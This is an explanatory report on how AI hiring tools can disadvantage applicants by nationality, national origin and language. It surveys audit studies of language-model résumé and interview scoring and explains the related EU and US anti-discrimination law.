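# Nationality, National Origin and Language Bias in AI Hiring Tools: Legal Exposure in the EU and the US

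## How hiring tools process language and origin, and the legal terms needed

AI hiring tools are programs that help employers find, sort and judge job applicants. Some choose who sees a job advert. Others extract data from résumés and rank the applicants, or transcribe recorded interviews and score the answers. *On the Right to Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Capasso, Arora and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 250 AI tools for human resources on the market, and recruitment is one of their common uses.

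A tool of this kind can favour or disfavour people by the country they come from, the passport they hold or the language they speak. It needs no field marked "nationality" to do so, because a name, a foreign university or a list of languages carries much the same information. The EU and the US both prohibit a good deal of this, but they divide the subject differently, and a rejection that breaks the law in one place may be legal in the other. Two firms usually have a hand in it: the vendor, which supplies the tool, and the employer, which hires with it. (The EU's AI Act of 2024, which classes recruitment systems as high-risk, mostly uses the words "provider" and "deployer".)

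### Where a tool acts, and where origin gets in

Researchers divide the hiring process in various ways. *Fairness, AI & recruitment* (Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga, 2024) lists four functions that software can take over: outreach, screening, assessment and coordination. Screening eliminates the most applicants. In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), which draws on records of 799,000 external applicants, the average posting attracted 233 people. About 36 passed the initial screen, 7 passed the first interview and 2 received offers, so roughly 197 of the 231 people who got no offer were eliminated at the screen.

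Advertising comes before any of that. The employer writes a job description, perhaps with a language model, and a platform's delivery algorithm selects the users who will see it. Language matters in the advert's wording ("native English speaker") and can also matter in the user's settings. Someone who keeps a phone in Turkish may never see an English advert, and if they never apply, they won't appear in the applicant records. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), a survey of the field, also places search and recommendation engines at this early stage. They rank candidates for employers and vacancies for job seekers.

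Applicants fill in a form and upload a résumé. The form often asks whether the applicant is already authorized to work in the country or would need the employer to sponsor a visa, and an employer can set the software to reject everyone who gives the unwanted answer. This is the most direct way citizenship can affect the result, and the easiest to find because the setting is chosen deliberately.

Parsing software then splits the résumé into fields such as name, education, jobs and skills. *Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (2023) lists the personal attributes that each block of a résumé can reveal, and some résumés also include a face photo or a short biography. Parsers are also more likely to misread foreign documents. In Germany, 1.0 is the top mark, so a graduate with a final grade of 1.3 did very well. A parser built for the American four-point scale would record that grade as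 barely passing, and every later step would rely on the error.

If a résumé is in a language the tool does not handle, it usually goes through machine translation first, which can lose information. The Polish *inżynier* is a degree title, but translating it as "engineer" turns it into a job. Signs of an applicant's origin tend to remain after translation. For example, Turkish men often state on a résumé whether they have done their military service, which indicates their background just as clearly in English.

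The tool now compares the résumé with the job. In the simplest version it counts keywords: *Better Together* (2025) describes a pipeline in which recruiters see a keyword-based match score beside each application and have no fixed rule for using it. Newer tools often use variants of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to turn each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector. With **r** for the résumé and **j** for the job description, a common measure of fit is the cosine of the angle between them:

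similarity = (**r** · **j**) / (‖**r**‖ ‖**j**‖)

The closer the result is to 1, the better the match. Everything in the résumé text can contribute to **r**, including the line "Hindi (native)". If the job description never mentions Hindi, that line may move **r** away from the job description's vector, which lowers the score without any change in the applicant's skills. The name of a college that rarely appeared in the model's training text could have the same effect.

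A large language model can replace this arithmetic. The vendor writes a prompt containing the job description, the résumé and an instruction to give a mark out of 100, and the model returns a mark, often with a paragraph of reasons. The applicant's name, languages and any foreign degree reach the model as ordinary text unless the vendor removes them, and removing only the name leaves the rest. The reasons are weak evidence of why a mark was low, because the model generates them like any other text and they may not match the computation that produced the mark. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) cites processing speeds of about one résumé per second, at which 233 applicants would take about four minutes.

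In AI interviews, a candidate's accent can affect the score. Speech recognition turns the recording into text, and a model scores the text. A recogniser trained mostly on American speakers may mishear an Indian or Turkish speaker, transcribing "regression test" as "aggression test" and making a competent answer look muddled. Some products also analyse vocal characteristics and facial expressions, and in those accent can affect the score directly. (Capasso and colleagues recount how reporters at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk got considerably different results from one video interview system by adding a scarf or a bookshelf.) In the pipeline that *Better Together* studied, the AI interview takes place before a recruiter reviews the applications, so accent can affect the outcome before any human has looked at the résumé.

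It is hard to find out which of these steps produced a difference. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, follows vacancies through seven stages. Employers set the requirements, an agency analyst searches for candidates on an outside platform and draws up a shortlist, and the employer interviews and decides. The agency cannot see the platform's matching and ranking logic. Two of the steps that depend on the analyst's discretion are not documented, and there is no feedback loop to detect discriminatory outcomes after the shortlist is sent. An applicant could therefore be disadvantaged at almost any stage without any record of where it happened.

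### Nationality, national origin, ethnic origin, citizenship status, language

Lawyers and computer scientists call a feature such as a listed language a proxy when it is not itself protected but correlates with a characteristic that is. The standard example, which Capasso and colleagues repeat, is a zip code that stands in for race in a segregated city. They add that names and spoken languages may correlate with certain migration backgrounds. In law, a Turkish name or degree could be a proxy for several different characteristics.

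Take a woman who was born in Turkey, holds German citizenship and applies for jobs in English.

In EU law, nationality is the legal bond between a person and a state. Her nationality is German, the same as that of someone whose family has lived in Bavaria for three centuries.

Her national origin is Turkish. This American term comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, defined it broadly in its *Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination* (2016) to include the place a person or their ancestors came from and the physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national group. Changing citizenship does not alter it. Her daughter, born in Berlin, would also have a Turkish national origin.

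The nearest EU term to "national origin" is "ethnic origin", which depends on a combination of factors such as common nationality, religion, language and culture. A candidate born in Izmir might be ethnically Turkish, Kurdish or Armenian, so a hiring tool cannot determine her ethnic origin from her birthplace alone.

Citizenship status is a US legal term for an applicant's standing under immigration law, such as citizen, permanent resident, refugee or visa holder. A separate statute, the Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986, covers it. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports that the EEOC has deleted a reminder about the Act from its national-origin web page, but the deletion does not change the Act. An applicant's status depends on where she applies. A German citizen can tick "no permit needed" when applying in Berlin but may need a visa to work in New York.

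The applicant grew up speaking Turkish, uses German in daily life and has written her application in English, perhaps with small signs that it is her third language. Neither Title VII nor the EU's equality directives list language as a protected ground, so a complaint about it generally has to be based on national origin or ethnic origin. In the US, language and national origin are fairly closely connected. Ogletree Deakins' *Workplace Language Rules and the EEOC's Renewed Focus*, a law firm's note from October 2026, quotes the EEOC's view that a primary language is "often an essential national origin characteristic".

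The legal terms matter because an applicant with a German passport and a degree from Istanbul could be rejected for the same job on different grounds. If a New York employer's form rejects her because she needs a visa, that most naturally raises a question of citizenship status. If the tool marks down her Istanbul degree, the question is one of national origin in New York and probably ethnic origin in Berlin. A Berlin employer that required a German passport would exclude her Polish neighbour but not her.

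### The two forms of discrimination

In US law, disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected ground. The EU counterpart, direct discrimination, means treating a person less favourably on a protected ground than another is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation. Because of the words "would be", a claimant can use a hypothetical person for comparison instead of finding a real one. A scoring rule that subtracts ten points for a Turkish birthplace is a clear example of both, at least where birthplace stands for a protected ground.

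Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one protected group more than others. A preference for "native-level written English" does not mention origin, but it will exclude more people born in Turkey than people born in Ohio. Under US law, an employer can defend such a practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The EU term is indirect discrimination, and the defense is objective justification, which requires the practice to pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

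Language models fit poorly into the legal division between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Suppose a model gives a résumé 81, but gives the same résumé 74 after someone adds "Hindi (native)". This looks like disparate impact, because nobody wrote a rule about Indians and the employer applied one scoring procedure to everyone. But it also looks a lot like disparate treatment, because the applicant lost seven points for a trait tied to national origin, with everything else equal. The case is difficult partly because an organisation may not know that its system has picked up such a correlation.

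In the US, the choice between the two is now also political. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as currently interpreted and applied, particularly by the EEOC. The EEOC has also moved away from disparate-impact claims. But the provisions remain in the statute, which private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

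### An invented case: one tool, two cities

A company hires software testers in New York and Berlin, using the same tool from an outside vendor in both cities. Applicants can submit a résumé in any language. The tool processes English and German directly and machine-translates everything else into English. A large language model then marks each résumé out of 100 against the job description, and a recruiter interviews everyone above a cut-off. The job requires good working English in both cities, but no German or Hindi. The company's staff can see the marks but have no access to the vendor's prompt or model.

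After a year the numbers look like this:

| City | Applicants | Number | Advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Indian degree or Hindi on the résumé | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| New York | Everyone else | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| Berlin | Application translated from Polish or Turkish | 150 | 27 | 18% |
| Berlin | Application in English or German | 450 | 135 | 30% |

The New York group includes US citizens who studied in Bangalore, Indian citizens on visas, and people born in New Jersey who list Hindi because their parents spoke it at home. In Berlin, most of the Polish speakers are Polish citizens, and therefore EU citizens. Some of the Turkish speakers are Turkish citizens and others are German citizens.

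Neither the company nor the vendor meant to disfavour any of these people, and nobody yet knows why they do worse. The model may give lower scores for the word "Hindi" or the names of Indian colleges. The translations may omit qualifications. The groups may also differ in testing experience, which would be a legitimate reason for some or all of the gap.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

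The usual way to express such a gap is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = (selected in the group ÷ applicants in the group) ÷ (highest selection rate of any group)

For the New York applicants with an Indian degree or Hindi, that gives 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.67.

Under the US four-fifths rule of thumb, federal enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above it. The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are included in the EEOC's regulations (EEOC, 2024). In New York, 40 of the 200 applicants advanced, and 48 would have had to advance for the ratio to reach 0.8. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements may apply to selection tools that use AI. EU law has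 no fixed threshold like the four-fifths rule.

The rule is only a rough test, and the guidelines allow for exceptions. A gap smaller than one-fifth can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the result is not statistically significant. With a tenth of the New York applicants, 4 out of 20 would have advanced in one group and 18 out of 60 in the other. The ratio would still be 0.67, but one more success in the smaller group would raise it to 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold. With the full numbers, a gap this wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if both groups were equally likely to advance.

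Dividing the process into stages can also hide a gap. If a group passes the parser, the scoring model and the interview at 90% of the leading group's rate each time, every stage meets the four-fifths threshold. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the threshold. The guidelines call for evaluating the total selection process first, and usually its components only if the total shows an adverse impact. This approach catches the cumulative gap but can miss a harmful screen whose effect is canceled out by a later stage.

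The company might also not think to compute these ratios, because the guidelines call for records by sex and by a few broad racial and ethnic groups, but not by whether an application was translated from Polish. In its 2026 regulatory agenda, the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, so anyone relying on the four-fifths rule should first check whether it is still in force.

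## What tests of hiring models have found

In the invented case, nobody could tell whether the New York tool lowered scores for the word "Hindi" or whether the two groups differed in testing experience. Applicant records seldom settle such a question, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. Researchers therefore write the applications themselves. They copy a résumé, change one signal, such as the name or a listed language, and give both versions to the model. If the scores differ by more than the model's ordinary random variation, the changed signal caused the difference.

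Economists first used this method on human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered help-wanted adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Testing a language model costs much less than testing employers, so recent tests run to hundreds of thousands of judgments. Most use a general-purpose model with a prompt the researchers wrote. A commercial product adds the vendor's prompt, a résumé parser and a cut-off score, and any of these could shrink or enlarge an effect.

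### Names alone

The most reassuring results come from tests that change only the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) paired profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black American or distinctively White. They attached the pairs to 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the US and told 14 models to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment had measured among human employers at 108 Fortune 500 firms.

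Of the 13 later models, four showed no clear gap and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. OpenAI's models went from favouring White names in 2023 to slightly favouring Black names in 2024, and the one released in March 2026 had no detectable gap. Gao and colleagues think this fits a change in post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text, but they did not test that explanation.

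Even the largest of these gaps, 3.01 points, is small by the four-fifths rule. If 30% of the favoured group advances, the impact ratio is about 0.90, above the rule's 0.80 threshold. Still, some applicants in both groups lost an interview because of a name. With GPT-3.5-turbo, only the White-named applicant advanced in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant advanced in 443.

The test used only names associated with Black or White Americans, which limits what it can show about national origin bias. A developer who has trained a model to treat Emily and Lakisha alike may never have tested it with names like Priya or Agnieszka.

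In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) put names from eight locales, including Mexico, Ghana, Japan and China, on English-language résumés for jobs in 40 occupational groups. Twelve models then rated how well each résumé matched the job, from 1 to 10. Each model rated 80 variations of each of 400 résumé-job pairs, for a total of 32,000 ratings. In LLaMA-1, an early model from Meta, race affected the ratings in about 80% of occupations. The later Llama models and the GPT series showed no clear racial bias, but the newest Mistral version tested still showed some.

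There are two reasons to be cautious about the findings of no bias. The analysis sorted the names into US racial categories, so it could not show whether a model treated Japanese and Chinese names differently. It also used a form of regression that sets weak effects to exactly zero, so a zero does not rule out a weak effect. The choice of test can change the result. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no clear racial bias in this study but a highly significant bias in the larger paired test by Gao and colleagues.

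Iso and colleagues also varied the university on the résumé among Ivy League universities, historically Black colleges, women's colleges and lesser-known colleges. These changes affected the ratings more often than changes of name did. In one case, the share of occupations affected rose from 20% in Llama 3 to 40% in the newer Llama 3.1. The categories were all American, but a model that distinguishes between American colleges could plausibly also distinguish between Ohio State and a college in Bangalore. A test that changes only names would not detect this.

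Other name tests have found bias in different directions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. An and colleagues (2024) found that models writing hiring-decision emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, with acceptance rates that varied across 820 prompt templates. By contrast, when Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic context to the prompt, models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. It would therefore be unsafe to assume that a new model is neutral or that any bias it has will favour the traditionally advantaged groups.

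### Listed languages on anonymised résumés

An employer worried about names might delete them from résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the details that remain. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore that did not require a particular language or ethnicity, and generated one résumé for each, with placeholders instead of a name and contact details. They then added different versions of a short section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version lists English, Malay and volunteering in crowd control at a mosque. Another lists English, Tamil and cricket, and a third lists English, German, Dutch and membership of a sailing club.

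The test used 41 résumés with the same qualifications for each of 100 jobs, or 4,100 in total. Each set of 41 had five versions for each of eight groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian, each male and female) and one résumé without the extra section.

Removing the names did little to hide applicants' ethnicity. When the researchers asked models to guess it, the models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 on an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, did about as well with only the language line as with the whole section. When that line was removed too, its score fell to 0.130. Thirty-two volunteers also identified every group correctly when they saw all the clues.

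The researchers removed hobbies first, then volunteering, then activities, and languages last. So the experiment shows that a language line is enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that deleting the line would hide it. A model could presumably still infer ethnicity from the mosque. For many jobs the employer can't delete the line anyway, because it needs to know which languages the applicant speaks.

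Tan and colleagues also tested whether 18 models treated candidates differently by ethnicity when making hiring judgments. In one task, a model chose between a résumé with the extra section and the plain one for the same job. A tie counted as half a win, so a model that ignored the section would produce a win rate of 50% for every group. On average, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Chinese and Caucasian versions tended to rank highest and Indian and Malay versions lowest, and this order was moderately to strongly consistent across models.

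All the versions with the extra section, including the Indian and Malay ones, did better than the plain résumé, but some groups benefited more than others. In occupations without a clear gender majority, Chinese versions had an average win rate of 0.648 and Indian versions 0.580. When applicants compete for the same interview slots, a smaller benefit puts them at a disadvantage, much as a penalty would.

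In the second task, the models marked each résumé out of 100, and the researchers counted how often each group had a résumé that reached the top mark for its job. If the models had ignored the extra section, all 41 résumés would have tied and every group would have scored 100%. The average was about 30%, and the gap between the best and worst groups was 6.3 percentage points. The models routinely gave different marks to equally qualified applicants, and only part of that variation was linked to ethnicity. An employer that uses such marks to choose between close candidates has a reliability problem as well as a possible discrimination problem.

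Hobbies and clubs may be evidence of ability. A robotics club, for example, could reasonably count in favour of an engineer. The researchers therefore ran a language-only experiment, in which one résumé differed from the plain version only by a line listing languages. The experiment covered 98 jobs and four models. Each pair of résumés appeared in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first or second, and each model made 3,920 comparisons, including both orders.

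The résumé version with Chinese-associated languages had the highest win rate in all four models. Its lead over the lowest group ranged from 0.8 percentage points in a small Mistral model to 13.3 points in GPT-5-mini. In GPT-5-mini, it had a win rate of 0.89 against the plain résumé, compared with about 0.76 for the lowest group. The differences between the language groups were highly statistically significant in every model, though the 0.8-point gap in the Mistral model would rarely change a decision.

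This is the most direct evidence available here on the New York question, because it isolates the effect of a line much like "Hindi (native)", but it doesn't settle the question. The study used Tamil to represent Indian applicants and took place in a setting where Mandarin is widely useful in business, so a model could have treated Mandarin as a skill even though no advert required it. The Caucasian versions also listed three languages, while nearly all the Malay and Tamil ones listed two, and a model that rewards the number of languages would produce some of the same gap. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose recognisable markers and say that the size of the gaps measures the models' vulnerability to such cues, rather than rates of discrimination in real hiring.

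### Country of origin and nationality

*A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on hiring decisions in Dutch. Some prompts stated the applicant's gender and country of origin, and others used first names to suggest them. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Dutch model Geitje-7B-Ultra and EuroLLM-9B-Instruct, which covers European languages. All four showed some degree of social bias.

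All four models were also sensitive to how the researchers worded the prompt. Published results on a model are therefore a weak guide for employers to how a product built on it will behave, because the vendor's prompt will differ from the benchmark's and the vendor can later change it without changing the model.

*Auditing Bias in AI-Based Hiring Systems* (Shkajoti, 2026), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, tested an older type of matching tool built on Sentence-BERT, a BERT variant that scores matches by cosine similarity. The thesis used synthetic CVs with the same structure and similar lengths, and compared applicants of three other nationalities with an Italian baseline. The differences in scores looked small but became more apparent when the thesis ranked the CVs by score.

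An example shows how that can happen. Suppose 100 applicants have marks spread evenly between 70 and 80, and the employer interviews the top ten. Someone with 79.4 is about seventh. If stating their nationality lowers the mark by half a point, to 78.9, they fall to about twelfth and get no interview. An audit that reports only average marks will therefore tend to understate the effect on applicants, because half a point out of 100 looks trivial as an average but decides the outcome for anyone near the cut-off.

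There is little evidence from products in actual use. The closest comes from *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), by Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, all employees of Malt, a company in Paris. They built synthetic profiles from data on a large European freelance marketplace and scored them with Gemini 2.0 Flash, partly because the marketplace uses that model. The test was entirely in French. The profiles described software developers and varied in skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education and first name (European male, European female or Arabic male).

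The researchers combined 10,800 profiles with 16 project descriptions, and the model scored each of the 172,800 pairs three times. On average, an Arabic name made very little difference to the score. The model penalized freelancers most heavily for having too little experience or no history on the platform. But it sometimes weighted the same qualification differently for different groups. A model might, for instance, give one group less credit for a master's degree and more for experience, and the two differences could cancel out across a balanced set of profiles, leaving an average gap near zero. Real applicants are not balanced in that way, so the group would be at a disadvantage if many of its members had master's degrees but little experience.

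The study is good evidence about a model that a platform uses, tested in a format similar to the platform's own. It is not an audit of the live product, because the researchers wrote their own prompt and did not measure which freelancers real clients saw or hired. They also left out Arabic female names, because very few developers on the platform had them.

### Several signals together

Real applicants rarely reveal their background through only one clue. A woman from Egypt may have an Egyptian name, list Arabic and belong to an association of Arab engineers. Keita and colleagues changed such clues together in 2,484 anonymised résumés. They wrote twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American. The work history, education and skills stayed the same, but the name and title, pronouns, descriptive words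 such as "decisive" or "empathetic", and a closing clause about affiliations varied. The Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions also mentioned a language in that clause.

Five models processed every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. Each time, they estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. The clearest result was that the male versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

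The differences between racial and ethnic groups were much less consistent. For the ordinary recruiter reading the full profile, the researchers made 30 comparisons between groups in each model. Nineteen were significant in GPT-3.5, 17 in GPT-4o-mini and 16 in DeepSeek, but only five in Mistral and none in Llama. Whether an employer's tool treats candidates differently by origin could therefore depend on which model the vendor chose.

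Unexpectedly, Asian versions ranked highest on average, and White and Native American versions lowest. In a separate check, models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions as intended at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. The lowest-ranked groups were therefore the ones the models identified least often, and the ranking may partly reflect that rather than bias about any particular group.

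The language always appeared alongside the name and in the same clause as the affiliations, so any of them could have raised or lowered the salary estimate. Combining these details makes the versions look more like real applications than those in a name test, but a claimant or auditor could not use them to tell whether "Arabic" itself changed the estimate. A salary estimate is also quite different from a decision to interview, and the requests named no vacancy. GPT-3.5 has since been retired.

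### Speaking style

The way someone phrases an interview answer can reveal their origin even after names are removed. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) asked 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland to record answers to five general interview questions. After technical losses, 99 Indian and 95 UK transcripts remained. The researchers replaced names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders, then asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to rate the answers on scales from 1 to 5.

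GPT-4o and Gemini both rated the Indian transcripts lower than the UK transcripts on hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median ratings were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian group and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the UK group. GPT-4o also rated the Indian transcripts lower on self-promotion, but Gemini's ratings showed no significant difference.

Transcripts with longer sentences or simpler wording tended to get lower ratings, so the researchers checked whether such features explained the gap. After they adjusted for sentence length, readability, vocabulary variety and the use of hedging or assertive words, the UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling.

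The two groups were not well matched, so the results do not establish that the models penalise Indian English. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half the UK participants were 30 or older, and many may have had more work experience to talk about. The UK participants also spoke English as their first language, while the Indian participants reported professional fluency. The ratings may therefore reflect better stories, greater ease in English, a preference for British ways of answering, or some mixture of these. Transcription errors may also have contributed. The team used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which can be less accurate for non-Western accents, although a manual check of 30% of the transcripts found that most errors involved names and other details that the researchers later replaced.

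In a second experiment in the same study, the researchers gave 50 of the Indian transcripts eight different names each. The names suggested a man or a woman, North or South India, and an upper or lower caste. GPT-4o rated all 400 versions. Region and caste had no significant effect, and small effects of gender did not hold up in follow-up tests.

The name experiment found that GPT-4o did not rate the same answers differently when one Indian name replaced another. It did not include Indian transcripts with British names, so it did not test whether an Indian name lowers an applicant's score compared with a British one. It also could not explain the gap between the two countries, which appeared in transcripts with no names. An employer's hiring tool could therefore pass a name test and still give lower marks to a whole group of speakers.

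### Accent and transcription

The usual measure of a transcription system is its word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + deleted words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

If an applicant says "I ran the regression test before each release" and the software writes "I ran the aggression test before each lease", two of the eight words are wrong and the word error rate is 0.25. An error in "the" counts as much as one in "regression", although only the second is likely to lower a software tester's score. Two applicants with the same error rate could therefore be affected quite differently.

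*Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) measured the error rates of several common transcription services in preparation for an experiment on subtitles. The researchers used four recorded talks by South Asian men and generated two soundtracks for each, one with an American accent and one with an Indian accent. Google Meet made the most errors, with an average rate of 0.31 across the recordings, even though the sound was clear. That figure combines both accents, so it doesn't show how the service's accuracy differed between them.

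In the experiment, 207 people in the US then watched the talks with either accurate or faulty subtitles. Faulty subtitles lowered the speaker's average rating by about the same amount for both accents, from 3.98 to 3.48 out of 5 for the Indian accent and from 3.88 to 3.43 for the American one. Everyone who watched a given talk with faulty subtitles saw the same errors, whichever accent they heard. In real use, a speaker whose accent causes the software to make more errors would be marked down more often.

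Human viewers of a talk are only a rough substitute for a model that scores an interview, because they could hear the speaker and correct some transcription errors. A model that reads only the transcript can't hear the speaker, so errors might affect it more, or less if it can guess the intended word from context. Neither Kadoma and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues report an important figure, the error rate for non-native speakers in an actual interview product, measured on the technical vocabulary of the job. General figures for meeting software are not a substitute.

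### The language of the documents

The invented tool in Berlin had a different problem, because some applications arrived in Polish or Turkish. A model that reads a language poorly may miss applicants' qualifications even if it isn't biased against people who speak that language. *JobResQA* (Carrino, Estrella and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand résumés and job descriptions in five languages, using 581 questions about 105 pairs of documents. A simple question might be whether the candidate meets the educational requirements, and a harder one might be how far experience in one field would transfer to another. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with one written by a human. A score above 0.6 meant the answer was correct apart from minor details.

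These are the average scores for five of the nine models:

| Model | English | Spanish | German | Italian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

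Every model did best in English, but the models differed in which other languages they handled poorly. Mistral Large scored only 0.04 points lower in German than in English. Llama 3.1 70B was poor in Italian and acceptable in German, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B was acceptable in Italian and poor in German. A vendor that upgraded from one to the other would have fixed the problem for Italian applicants but created one for German applicants, and testing only in English would have shown a slight improvement.

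Some of the drop may have little to do with comprehension. The scoring also checked whether the model replied in the language of the question, so a model that understood a German résumé but answered in English could lose marks, which would hardly matter in a hiring tool. The documents were translations from English, checked and corrected in part by native speakers, and may be easier or harder to read than résumés written by people in Germany or Italy. The test used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and stronger models have appeared since. It did not include Polish or Turkish. Carrino and colleagues asked questions about résumés without rejecting anyone, so their scores show one way applicants could be disadvantaged, but not how many would be.

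The language of the prompt can also affect how a model judges foreign institutions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for advice on universities, travel and moving to another city, in English and five other languages. The title of their paper, *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, refers to a case in which GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 out of 10 in English and 10 in Chinese. GPT-4 was less biased in English but still showed considerable bias in other languages. When it rated universities, its English ratings were closest to the overall pattern across languages and its German ratings were furthest from it.

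These requests for advice involved no applicants. But a hiring tool must also assess foreign degrees, and it may run in German for a job in Berlin and in English for one in New York. If the same tendency carries over, a Tsinghua graduate's résumé could get different scores in the two cities, and a test conducted entirely in English would not reveal the difference.

Applicants who write in another language often have another nationality too, so a test has to vary both to separate their effects. None of the experiments described here does so. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit of ChatGPT, compared Dutch names with White American ones, which can help distinguish a disadvantage for foreigners from one for ethnic minorities. But the audit ran entirely in Dutch, so it could not measure the effect of language. The Berlin figures combine the effects of nationality, document language and machine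 translation, and evidence on names, nationality or reading comprehension alone is not enough to determine which of these lowered the applicants' chances.

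## US law: which differences by origin, citizenship or language are covered

If a test like the one by Tan and colleagues showed that the New York tool takes marks off for "Hindi (native)", an applicant who lost an interview that way would still need a statute that covers the reason. Three federal statutes each cover part of the subject. Title VII prohibits discrimination by national origin. Section 1981, which dates from 1866, protects people of every ancestry and, in some courts, people treated worse for being noncitizens or for being citizens. Section 1324b, from the immigration act of 1986, deals mainly with citizenship status. Only Title VII allows a claim without proof of intent, which matters a good deal when nobody programmed the software to consider origin. State and city laws add protection.

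### National origin under Title VII

Title VII applies to most private employers with 15 or more employees, as the law firm Proskauer notes. It prohibits refusing to hire someone because of national origin but doesn't define the term. The EEOC's *Guidelines on Discrimination Because of National Origin*, issued in 1980 as 29 CFR Part 1606, define it broadly to include ancestry and linguistic traits.

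The guidelines also list situations that the agency examines "with particular concern". These are cases where an employer may have rejected someone for marrying into a national origin group, belonging to an organisation that promotes the group's interests, attending a school, church, temple or mosque that the group generally uses, or having a name or a spouse's name associated with the group. The list predates résumé-scoring software, but it fits the signals of national origin used in recent experiments well, such as the mosque volunteering that Tan and colleagues added to résumés.

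The EEOC's 2016 guidance extends protection to "real or perceived" national origin, so a mistaken guess about origin is no defense. If a model infers that a Pakistani American applicant is Indian because she lists Hindi, and scores her lower as a result, she has the same claim as an Indian applicant. The guidance also covers discrimination by one member of a group against another, so an employer cannot defend a ranking that discriminates against Indian applicants by showing that the recruiter who approved it is Indian.

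The EEOC may soon rescind its 1980 guidelines (part 1606). Its 2026 agenda listed the rescission at the final-rule stage, with a target date of July 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. On August 26, another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), still described the rescission as expected. Agenda dates often slip, so anyone relying on the guidelines would need to check the Federal Register for a later rule.

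The agency's stated reason is fairly narrow. In the agenda entry, quoted in Berkshire Associates' *The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Publishes Regulatory Agenda*, the agency objects that the guidelines presume some English-only workplace rules to be unlawful, even though a 1991 act made plaintiffs prove disparate impact. The objection does not concern names, accents or foreign degrees, but the entry covers the guidelines as a whole, so the passages on those subjects would be removed too.

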